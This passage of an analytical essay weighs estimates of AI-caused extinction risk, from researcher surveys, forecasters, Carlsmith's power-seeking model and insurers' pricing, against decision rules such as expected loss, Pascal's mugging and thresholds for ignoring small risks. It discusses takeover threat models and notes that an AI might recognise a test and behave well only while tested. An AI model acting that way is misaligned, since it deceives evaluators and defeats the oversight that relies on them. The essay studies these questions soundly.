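Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the largest survey, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction: how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at some point, how likely it was to do so within 100 years, or how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI.

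The median answer was 5% with or without the deadline, and 10% for extinction through loss of control. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the versions were assigned at random, and large random groups shouldn't differ in this direction if they were reporting settled beliefs.

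The answers also varied widely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the general question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Anyone applying the decision rule has to choose between the mean and the median. A safety programme that removed a tenth of the risk would remove half a percentage point using the median and 1.6 points using the mean. The mean is the better guide if any of the respondents might be right and we can't tell which, but the median is better if the high answers mostly come from people who picked a round number without much thought.

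Wording made an even bigger difference to the questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every job only by 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates should have been close together.

Some researchers object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers also declined, the survey's estimates of risk would be too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also reports that respondents who had thought little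 or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

That is good evidence that the 5% did not come only from people already deeply worried about AI, but it also raises doubts about what the number means. If people who can hardly remember considering a subject give the same answer as people who have studied it, many of them may be using 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". They might have answered 1% almost as readily, which would cut the fair premium by four-fifths.

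Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question, and the median answer before the event began was in the 40–60% band. These people were presumably more worried than most, since they had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

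*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* (2026) presents the results of a survey AI Impacts ran in 2024. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for slowing or stopping is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

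### Asking forecasters

AI researchers know about AI, but most have no particular skill at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from both groups ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

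The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is old, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions, forecasters with high and low estimates of long-run risk had done about equally well. But anyone who reached 0.38% partly by expecting slow progress now has a reason to raise that estimate, because there will be more years before 2100 in which powerful systems could go wrong.

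Later forecasts are higher. In March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The AI share is about eight times the estimate from the tournament's superforecasters in 2022, but this doesn't show that opinion has changed that much, because Metaculus users are a different group and near-extinction is more likely than extinction.

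Individuals who work on AI disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Amodei at 10–25% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures wouldn't make sense, because they have different time frames and depend on different assumptions about what governments will do.

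### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show where such a number might come from in a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. He gave 65% to it becoming possible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and 80% to people having strong incentives to build them. He then gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% to some systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to this growing until humanity lost control for good, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is

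0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Splitting the estimate into six steps is more useful than giving only the 5% total, because critics can say which step they doubt. But small disagreements multiply, so someone who made each of the six numbers a quarter lower would get 0.9%. Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10%. The steps also describe only one route to catastrophe, so a low total would not rule out catastrophe by another route.

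### The argument that these numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that governments often act on probabilities, but think a government needs to be able to explain where a probability came from before using it to restrict what people may do. They considered three ways of justifying such a probability and concluded that none works for AI.

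An insurer estimates probabilities from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. No such set exists for AI that could threaten humanity. A tested theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and work out how often a large one should hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave. That leaves personal judgement, which we can trust if the forecaster has been accurate on similar questions, but nobody has a record of accuracy on questions about human extinction.

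A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions can show that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but it is very little help in judging whether 0.38% should have been 0.038%. To reject 0.38% by the usual statistical standard, we would need about 790 independent questions to which the forecaster had given that probability, with the event never happening. The questions would also have to be similar to the one about AI, since someone who correctly gives a 0.38% chance to an upset in a local election might know nothing about AI.

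Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that the risk is zero, but they oppose using the estimates to justify costly restrictions. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

No existing estimate seems to deserve the trust we give an insurer's. It would be a mistake to calculate a safety budget from 0.38%, or from 5%, and treat the result as accurate to within a factor of ten. But policy may still need such estimates. As AI Impacts points out, a government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is already betting on a guess about benefits and harms, whether or not it states the guess. A government that rejects an expensive measure because the probabilities are unreliable is acting as though the risk is too low to justify the expense, and it has no better evidence for that assumption.

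AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that its survey disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. That claim can hold even if the 5% figure is badly wrong. A government could reasonably treat the survey as a reason to investigate the danger, and AI Impacts recommends more research over acting on the exact figures.

### Does not knowing call for more precaution?

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will turn out. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other future, and that we should go ahead with AI.

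Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Not knowing what would happen would hardly be a reason to relax. Nor could we list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of an attack is 1%, because the items may not be equally likely. History doesn't settle the probability, because the estimate depends on which past events people choose for comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

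This is a good reply to anyone who treats "unknown" as "small", but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that things would be fine. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance also has the problem he identified in the list of alien motives. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But we could divide the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", or into "AI kills everyone", "AI kills many people" and "AI kills nobody". If we give each outcome the same probability, extinction gets 50% in the first case and 33% in the second. Alexander's estimate for AI was also 33%, but he reached it by thinking about the question for years, and he says that any number other than 50% needs a specific argument.

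Admitting ignorance can pull a confident person's estimate towards the middle. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 0.01%, then admits that a colleague who says 10% is just as likely to be right. Their estimate should rise to about 5%. If the colleague admits the same thing, their estimate should fall to about 5%. The sceptic's estimate has changed by a factor of 500 and the colleague's only by a factor of two, which is why appeals to uncertainty tend to help people who want precautions. But the sceptic's estimate rises this much only if they give the higher number a serious chance of being right. If they give it one chance in 1,000, their estimate rises only to 0.02%.

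The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger argument from ignorance in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that economists should treat climate policy partly as insurance against the worst outcomes, although nobody knows how likely those outcomes are. From the studies then available, he estimated about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Limited data make it hard to judge how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and allowing for the chance that the spread is wider than it looks raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Statisticians say the distribution then has a fat tail, meaning the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases.

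Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 1-in-10 chance of happening each year, and each doubling in size halves the chance. Disasters of $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and so on then each add $100 million to the yearly expected loss. It takes 20 doublings to reach about $1 quadrillion, so there are 21 sizes of disaster and the expected loss is $2.1 billion. An analyst whose records stopped at $32 billion would find only $600 million of it. If each doubling instead cut the chance to a quarter of what it was, the expected loss would be about $200 million, and the same analyst would find almost all of it.

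Weitzman found that if the tail is fat enough and there is no limit to how much people care about near-total ruin, society should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the risk. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result depends on special assumptions about how bad ruin is. The same problem made a statistical life infinitely valuable when death was treated as having no money. If the loss from extinction is finite, the value of avoiding it is finite too, and how much to pay again depends on the probability.

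Weitzman's more lasting point is that an analyst who ignores anything outside the records may miss most of the expected loss. Whether this is true of AI depends on how quickly the probability falls as the disasters get bigger, which nobody knows. Climate scientists at least have physics and a long temperature record to constrain their guesses. In a later essay, Weitzman listed runaway computer systems, pandemics and asteroids among other catastrophes for which people might make a similar argument. If ignorance alone were enough to make the argument work for all of them, we couldn't use it to decide how to divide the money.

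The decision rule also depends on how much a precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe, and we know no more about that than about the starting risk. A safety rule might work, do nothing, or shift development to less careful developers. Not knowing the risk is therefore no reason for either more or less precaution, but it is a reason to favour precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse, and research that would help us find out how large the risk is.

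### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers stake their own money when they cover unknown risks, and many have backed away from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies have had trouble buying as much cover as they want.

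Insurers worry mostly about cases that a court could decide. EconoFact mentions the parents who sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, and a Florida jury that awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's autopilot. Even for losses like these, insurers lack the kind of records they have for houses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers can't price the risk without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are. It notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

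Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might sell AI developers catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the coverage limit. Probably no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million. Cristian Trout works for a company that hopes to underwrite AI risks, and so has an interest in showing that insurers can price them.

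This price roughly implies a probability. Trout reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of what they collect, so if they charge 6–10% of the limit, they would expect to pay out 2.4–6% of the limit each year. If every claim used up the whole limit, that would mean one claim every 17 to 42 years. The insurers probably believe the risk is somewhat lower, because they charge extra when they can't estimate a risk and have to keep a lot of capital in reserve.

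We could learn nothing about extinction from even a perfectly accurate insurance price, because a policy with a $300 million limit pays $300 million whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion. When insurers exclude a disaster from coverage, we can conclude only that they don't want to cover it at a price customers would pay, not that they think it is likely. The public remains exposed to the risk even if insurers leave the market, whether or not anyone has priced it.

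Trout's review of earlier catastrophes suggests that insurers estimate a danger fairly well when they know it exists. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the US government's official estimate was once in 20,000. A review of accident records in 1992 found that the insurers had been closer. This is encouraging for people who want underwriters to judge AI, although the Three Mile Island accident, two years before the 1981 study, may already have pushed premiums up.

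Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because their models included pandemics, but firms that insured businesses against interruption took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns.

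### Setting a price without claims

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the US government insure AI disasters too large for private companies to cover. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a large model, based on how risky experts thought the model was. The US scheme that covers nuclear accidents set its fees more crudely, by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. That gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

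Nobody could check the experts' answers against disasters, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. If 20% of them put the risk between 1% and 5%, but on average they had predicted that only 10% would, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.69. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each expert can expect their honest answer to be the one whose popularity the others underestimate. Developers would want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

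This might well get more honest estimates than an ordinary survey, where the answers have no consequences for the experts. But if most of the experts share a mistaken assumption about how AI will behave, they can be paid for honest estimates that are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to the resulting fee as much as to the 5%.

A market would also need a starting estimate. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge for poor safety practices. Investors would then have a financial reason to look for errors in the price. But they would have no reason to price in the risk of extinction, since a bondholder who ignored it would lose nothing extra if it happened.

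*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes five vials in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. Keeping the two groups separate should help prevent a writer's storytelling skill from determining the probability estimate.

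The stories can help people prepare for dangers that nobody had imagined, which insurers failed to do in 2001. They are less promising for estimating the total probability of catastrophe. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, even if it makes the story more believable. The underwriters might correctly put the chance of the subway attack at one in a million, even though an AI-assisted chemical attack of any kind was a thousand times more likely. The sum of the stories' probabilities will be too low if the writers miss some disasters, and too high if the underwriters confuse vividness with probability.

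In August 2026, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors made a more practical proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). They recommended that the US government copy an exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the programme have to take part. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that a similar exercise for AI would build expertise and might also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible stories.

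The Treasury's terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent for estimating probability than it seems. The Treasury specifies an attack and asks insurers what it would cost, not how likely it is, so the exercise provides the size of the loss for the decision rule but not its probability. Insurers are also estimating familiar kinds of damage to buildings, businesses and workers, while an AI disaster could spread across the world and set off other disasters.

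Knowing how much a catastrophe would cost would still be useful, because we could work out how much a precaution must reduce its probability to be worthwhile. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government at most about $7 million a year to run. If an AI version cost the same and helped officials prepare for a disaster of that size, it would break even by lowering the chance of the disaster by about 1 in 34,000.

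## How the advice changes from a remote chance to a likely disaster

Advice that suits someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% would be foolish for someone who puts it at 70%. A driver who worries about crashes puts on her seatbelt and sets off, but if she thought the trip had an even chance of killing her, she would stay at home. People who compare AI safety to seatbelts or house insurance are therefore assuming, perhaps without meaning to, that the chance of catastrophe is low.

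### The odds on a single drive

In 2025 about 1.10 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). A ten-mile drive therefore had about a 1-in-9-million chance of ending in a death. In the first half of 2026 the rate was 1.02, or nearly 1 in 10 million for the same drive, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). The risk to any one person in the car is lower, because the count includes pedestrians and cyclists and some cars carry passengers.

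The small risk of each drive adds up over a lifetime. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* puts an American's lifetime chance of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 101. That figure seems to include pedestrians and motorcyclists, and without them it would be about 1 in 150.

The chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is about one in ten million. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that whole risk is worth about $1. A seatbelt removes only part of it, but fastening one takes five seconds of the driver's time, worth about 3 cents, so buckling up is worthwhile on every trip.

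Few drivers have done this calculation, and for a long time most of them left the belt off. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* in the late 1970s, after years of advertising campaigns had failed. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. A driver who leaves the belt off saves a little effort and almost always arrives safely, and each safe trip makes the belt seem unnecessary.

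The psychologists had seen something similar with insurance. In a farm-management game, players could pay $500 to insure against each of several hazards that would cost them $495 on average. When the hazard was a 25% chance of losing $1,980, 73% of players bought the policy. When it was a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, enough to make them lose the farm, only 33% did. Risk-averse players would have been more willing to insure against the rarer, larger loss.

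Slovic and colleagues thought people might wear seatbelts more if they considered a lifetime of driving instead of one trip. They calculated that over 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. They showed 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip odds or the lifetime odds. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39% expected to wear belts more often, while only 10% of the others expected any change in their seatbelt use. But the researchers had also told the lifetime group that belts were important and the single-trip group that they were unnecessary, so the odds may not explain the whole difference. The study also measured only what people intended to do.

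Belt use has since passed 90%, but that took decades and laws requiring it. Buckling up is a sensible precaution against a remote danger, but its popularity is weak evidence that people take such precautions on their own.

### Pascal's mugging

Some critics say that arguments for AI safety resemble the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a man for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if the man refuses. The man is almost certain that the threat is nonsense. But whatever tiny probability he gives it, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that the expected loss, which is the probability times the loss, exceeds $10. If the man decides strictly by expected loss, he will pay this stranger and anyone else who makes the same kind of threat.

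The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should live as though God exists, however unlikely they find it, because they stand to gain or lose an eternity. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats the old objection that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Without evidence for either god, the infinite rewards give people reasons both to believe and not to believe. The mugger's victim can reason the same way, since paying might be what sets off the killing.

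A 5% risk is different. Bengio cites the AI researchers' median estimate to argue that people don't need Pascal's reasoning to worry about AI, and adds that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging", got so tired of people overlooking the role of low probability that he opened a forum comment by repeating the line "PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS".

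The mugging also depends on a loss with no upper limit. Even if we value each of the eight billion people now alive at $10 million, extinction would be an $80 quadrillion loss, and a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of it would be an expected loss of less than a tenth of a cent. The loss can grow without limit once someone adds all the people who might ever live. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives, which has the same expected value as saving 10²⁰ lives for certain. An argument for AI safety avoids this problem if it counts only people alive today, as Jones's baseline does.

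In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) discusses lawsuits that tried to stop physicists from running the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Before granting an injunction, a court weighs the harm on each side. That method fails when one side alleges the end of the planet, because any chance above zero seems to outweigh any harm on the other side. Jurisdictional problems kept the courts from ruling on the merits. Johnson proposes that judges instead look at how far they can trust the scientists' assurances. For example, the underlying theory might be defective, or the scientists might have made mistakes or have reasons to be biased. He expected courts to need such methods for other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines.

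### Ignoring small probabilities

A blunter way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a rule of this kind. It lets people multiply probabilities by losses in ordinary life while ignoring strangers who claim to have magic powers.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. Suppose we ignore risks below one in a million. The risk of a ten-mile drive is about a tenth of that, so the driver may leave her seatbelt off. She can repeat this reasoning before every drive of her life, although together those drives give her something like a 1-in-100 chance of being killed. Lewis makes the same point about looking both ways before crossing a road. He roughly estimates that not looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of injury each time. Someone who crossed once a day for 80 years without looking would have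 about a 20% chance of being hit.

The driver could apply the threshold to her lifetime of driving instead of each trip, but she could also apply it to her family's driving or the whole country's. A threshold alone doesn't determine how to group the risks. The decision rule avoids this problem because grouping a thousand trips multiplies both the belt's benefit and its inconvenience by a thousand.

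*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that such a rule also gives bad advice, or none, when every option falls below the threshold. It proposes rounding a probability down to zero only when our evidence is too coarse to tell it apart from zero. A lottery player would not round down odds of 1 in 300 million, because she knows them precisely. She would round down a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of magic powers, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish it from a 1-in-10³⁰ chance. Under this rule, the driver can't justify leaving her seatbelt off by rounding down her risk, because road records measure it well.

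Lewis argues that the worry shouldn't arise for risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against them. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Airliners still have enough power to fly with one engine out, and pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century, or a tenth of that, and astronomers look for it anyway. Lewis concedes that some of this effort may be excessive. But to show that it is, a critic would have to compare its cost with what it achieves, not just point out that the risk is tiny.

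One reader of Lewis's essay suggested drawing the line by the quality of the evidence instead. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance may be worth taking at face value if good statistics support it, whereas a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters, but he would rather lower the estimate to allow for it and then act on the lower number.

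That seems the better approach for AI. Someone who finds the idea outlandish might divide the researchers' 5% by 1,000, to get 1 in 20,000. This is still 50 times Lewis's threshold, and at $10 million per life, removing the risk would be worth $500 to each person. The sceptic should therefore still pay something, though far less than a believer would. The argument fails only for people with much lower estimates. A few forecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI below one in a million, and if they are right, rounding down may be reasonable.

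### One person's share of the protection

People who call AI safety a Pascalian gamble sometimes confuse the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that one person's contribution prevents it. Suppose the risk is 5%, and 100,000 people working on safety bring it down to 4%. If they all contribute equally, each of them lowers it by one in ten million, about the risk of dying on a ten-mile drive. A researcher could conclude from that figure that her work is too unlikely to make a difference to be worth doing.

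But a government that funded all 100,000 careers would reduce the risk of everyone dying by a full percentage point, which nobody would call a long shot. If her career is irrational, so are the other 99,999, even though together they do an enormous amount of good. With eight billion people alive, her share of that reduction saves 800 lives on average.

Lewis compares this to voting. One analysis he cites puts the chance of casting the decisive vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, so in an electorate of more than ten million it falls below one in a million. People who vote for what they think is the common good aren't falling for Pascal's mugging. Safety engineers are in much the same position. They design aircraft and bridges so that no single person's mistake will cause a disaster, so no single person's diligence is likely to prevent one.

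Votes are easier to reason about than research projects because officials count every vote equally. A research project might contribute nothing, or might speed up dangerous systems. Dividing a percentage point by 100,000 also assumes that somebody knows the programme as a whole lowers the risk by a percentage point. Even someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely should turn down a project if nobody can give a reason to expect it to help.

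### How much a person would pay to remove the risk

If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, as Jones has it, an average American should pay at most 180 years of consumption multiplied by the risk of death to remove that risk. The last column of the table takes into account that deep cuts in spending hurt more than shallow ones.

| Risk removed | Payment at 180 years per life | Payment if deeper cuts hurt more |
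|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (a ten-mile drive) | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | 9 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 90 years | 36 years |

Nine minutes of consumption is about $1. Someone with about 40 years to live can't give up ninety years of consumption. Simply multiplying the sacrifice means assuming that giving up the last dollar hurts no more than giving up the first.

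The last column comes from a simple model that drops this assumption. It uses Jones's value for a year of life, about 4.5 times a year's spending. Suppose that the value of spending follows its logarithm, as in the house-fire example, and that she gives up a share *x* of her consumption in every remaining year. Each year is then worth 4.5 + ln(1 − *x*). She is indifferent between paying and facing an immediate risk *p* of death when

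4.5 + ln(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × 4.5,

which gives *x* = 1 − *e*^(−4.5*p*). At 5% she would give up 20% of her consumption for life, not far from what plain multiplication suggests. At 50% she would give up 89% and live on about $6,000 a year. Choosing a different curve would change that number a good deal, and data on small everyday risks can't tell us which curve is right.

At a 50% chance of disaster, people's willingness to pay probably wouldn't be what limits safety spending. A country would run out of useful safety projects long before it had spent 89% of its income, and not building the dangerous system might be cheaper than any of them.

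### When disaster is the likely outcome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that anyone who built a superintelligent AI with present knowledge would produce a system whose drives had little to do with what its makers intended, and that it would predictably kill everyone. So they think talk of remote risks misses their point. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they say that they approve of society taking justified risks and don't demand a mathematical proof that an AI is safe, because they doubt one could exist. Even a proof about an ordinary computer can fail. A proof based on a circuit diagram might show that a program can't alter a certain memory cell, but attackers have altered protected cells by rapidly switching the ones on either side, because real transistors interfere with each other.

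If they are right, a precaution can pass the decision rule and still be far from enough. A safety measure as good as a seatbelt, which removes 45% of the risk, would cut a 1% risk to 0.55% and a 50% risk to 27.5%. The measure is worth far more against the larger risk, but hardly anyone would accept the 27.5% that remains. The rule compares driving with a belt to driving without one, and doesn't cover the option of not driving.

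We have to weigh the remaining risk against what people gain by going ahead. In the logarithmic model, a person would accept a 0.55% risk of death if AI immediately raised her consumption by 2.5% for life. To accept a 27.5% risk, she would need her consumption to rise more than fivefold. If extra spending lost its value faster than it does in this model, even an unlimited increase might not be enough. The model leaves out the longer lives that some people expect from AI, as well as everyone not yet born.

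House insurance is even less useful against a likely disaster. When the chance of a fire was 0.3%, the owner with $400,000 and a $300,000 house would pay up to $760 above the fair premium. If the chance were 95%, the fair premium would be $285,000, and the most she would pay is about $293,000. With the same one-third mark-up, an insurer would charge $380,000, which is more than the house is worth. If the house is already burning, the fair premium is the full $300,000, the same amount the insurer would pay her.

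A homeowner whose house is on fire should call the fire brigade instead of buying insurance, and it would make sense for her to pay the firefighters much more than she would ever have paid for a policy. A high probability of disaster makes insurance pointless and prevention more valuable, so "buy insurance" is an odd slogan for anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely. It is a little odd even from Amodei, who puts the risk at 10–25%, about the same as the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

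### Slowing down in the fog

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026) summarises it, argued that leading AI developers should slow down so that oversight and guardrails can be in place. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied with a driving comparison, which he repeats in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026). A driver is doing 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that she can barely see her own hand. In Häggström's view, Amodei is advising her to slow to about 50 km/h when she needs to stop.

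A follow-up essay by Amodei made Häggström think he had been too generous, and he now put the proposed speed at 85 km/h. Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström calculated that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, the promise would delay that by 84 days. Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would mean a delay of 12 to 18 months on the same assumption, but he didn't offer to adopt it alone.

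The benefit of slowing down in fog depends on how far the driver can see. If she takes a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, the car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. With 40 metres of visibility, she can stop before the edge if she has slowed to 50, but not if she has only slowed to 85. If she can't see past the bonnet, slowing to either speed only delays her going over the edge.

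In Häggström's analogy, the driver can see nothing through the fog. People who favour pacing must believe that developers can see some way ahead, so that tests would reveal a dangerous system while there was still time to stop. The two sides disagree about how good the tests are, and the driving comparison can't settle that. If an AI system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, developers would see less far ahead than they thought.

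### The reply from people who think the risk is modest or reducible

People who put the risk at a few percent agree that a driver should stop before a cliff, but they doubt that there is one ahead or think there is time to build a barrier. Bengio describes a possible path on which society invests enough in safety research, regulation and treaties to control the dangers of AI and still gets its benefits. This requires the precautions to work, and Downes isn't convinced that Amodei's proposed precautions would address the danger Amodei describes.

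The two camps' beliefs may also be closer than their numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods. A forecaster who says 5% has usually allowed for the chance that nobody does, or that researchers solve the problem first. Someone could think such a system would be 90% likely to kill everyone, put the chance that anyone builds it at 5%, and report a total risk of 4.5%. Her best advice to a company about to build the system would be to stop, even though a 4.5% risk sounds like a case for seatbelts.

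The decision depends mostly on how much danger remains after the precautions. A person who thinks the chance of disaster is 50%, but expects two years of research to lower it to 1%, has a strong reason to wait and then go ahead, unless she thinks waiting would lead to even more deaths, as a surgeon might with a dying patient. A person who starts at 5% and believes that nothing will lower it has no reason to spend money on safety. She has to choose between accepting the 5% and doing without the technology.

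## The cost of safety when it is paid in money

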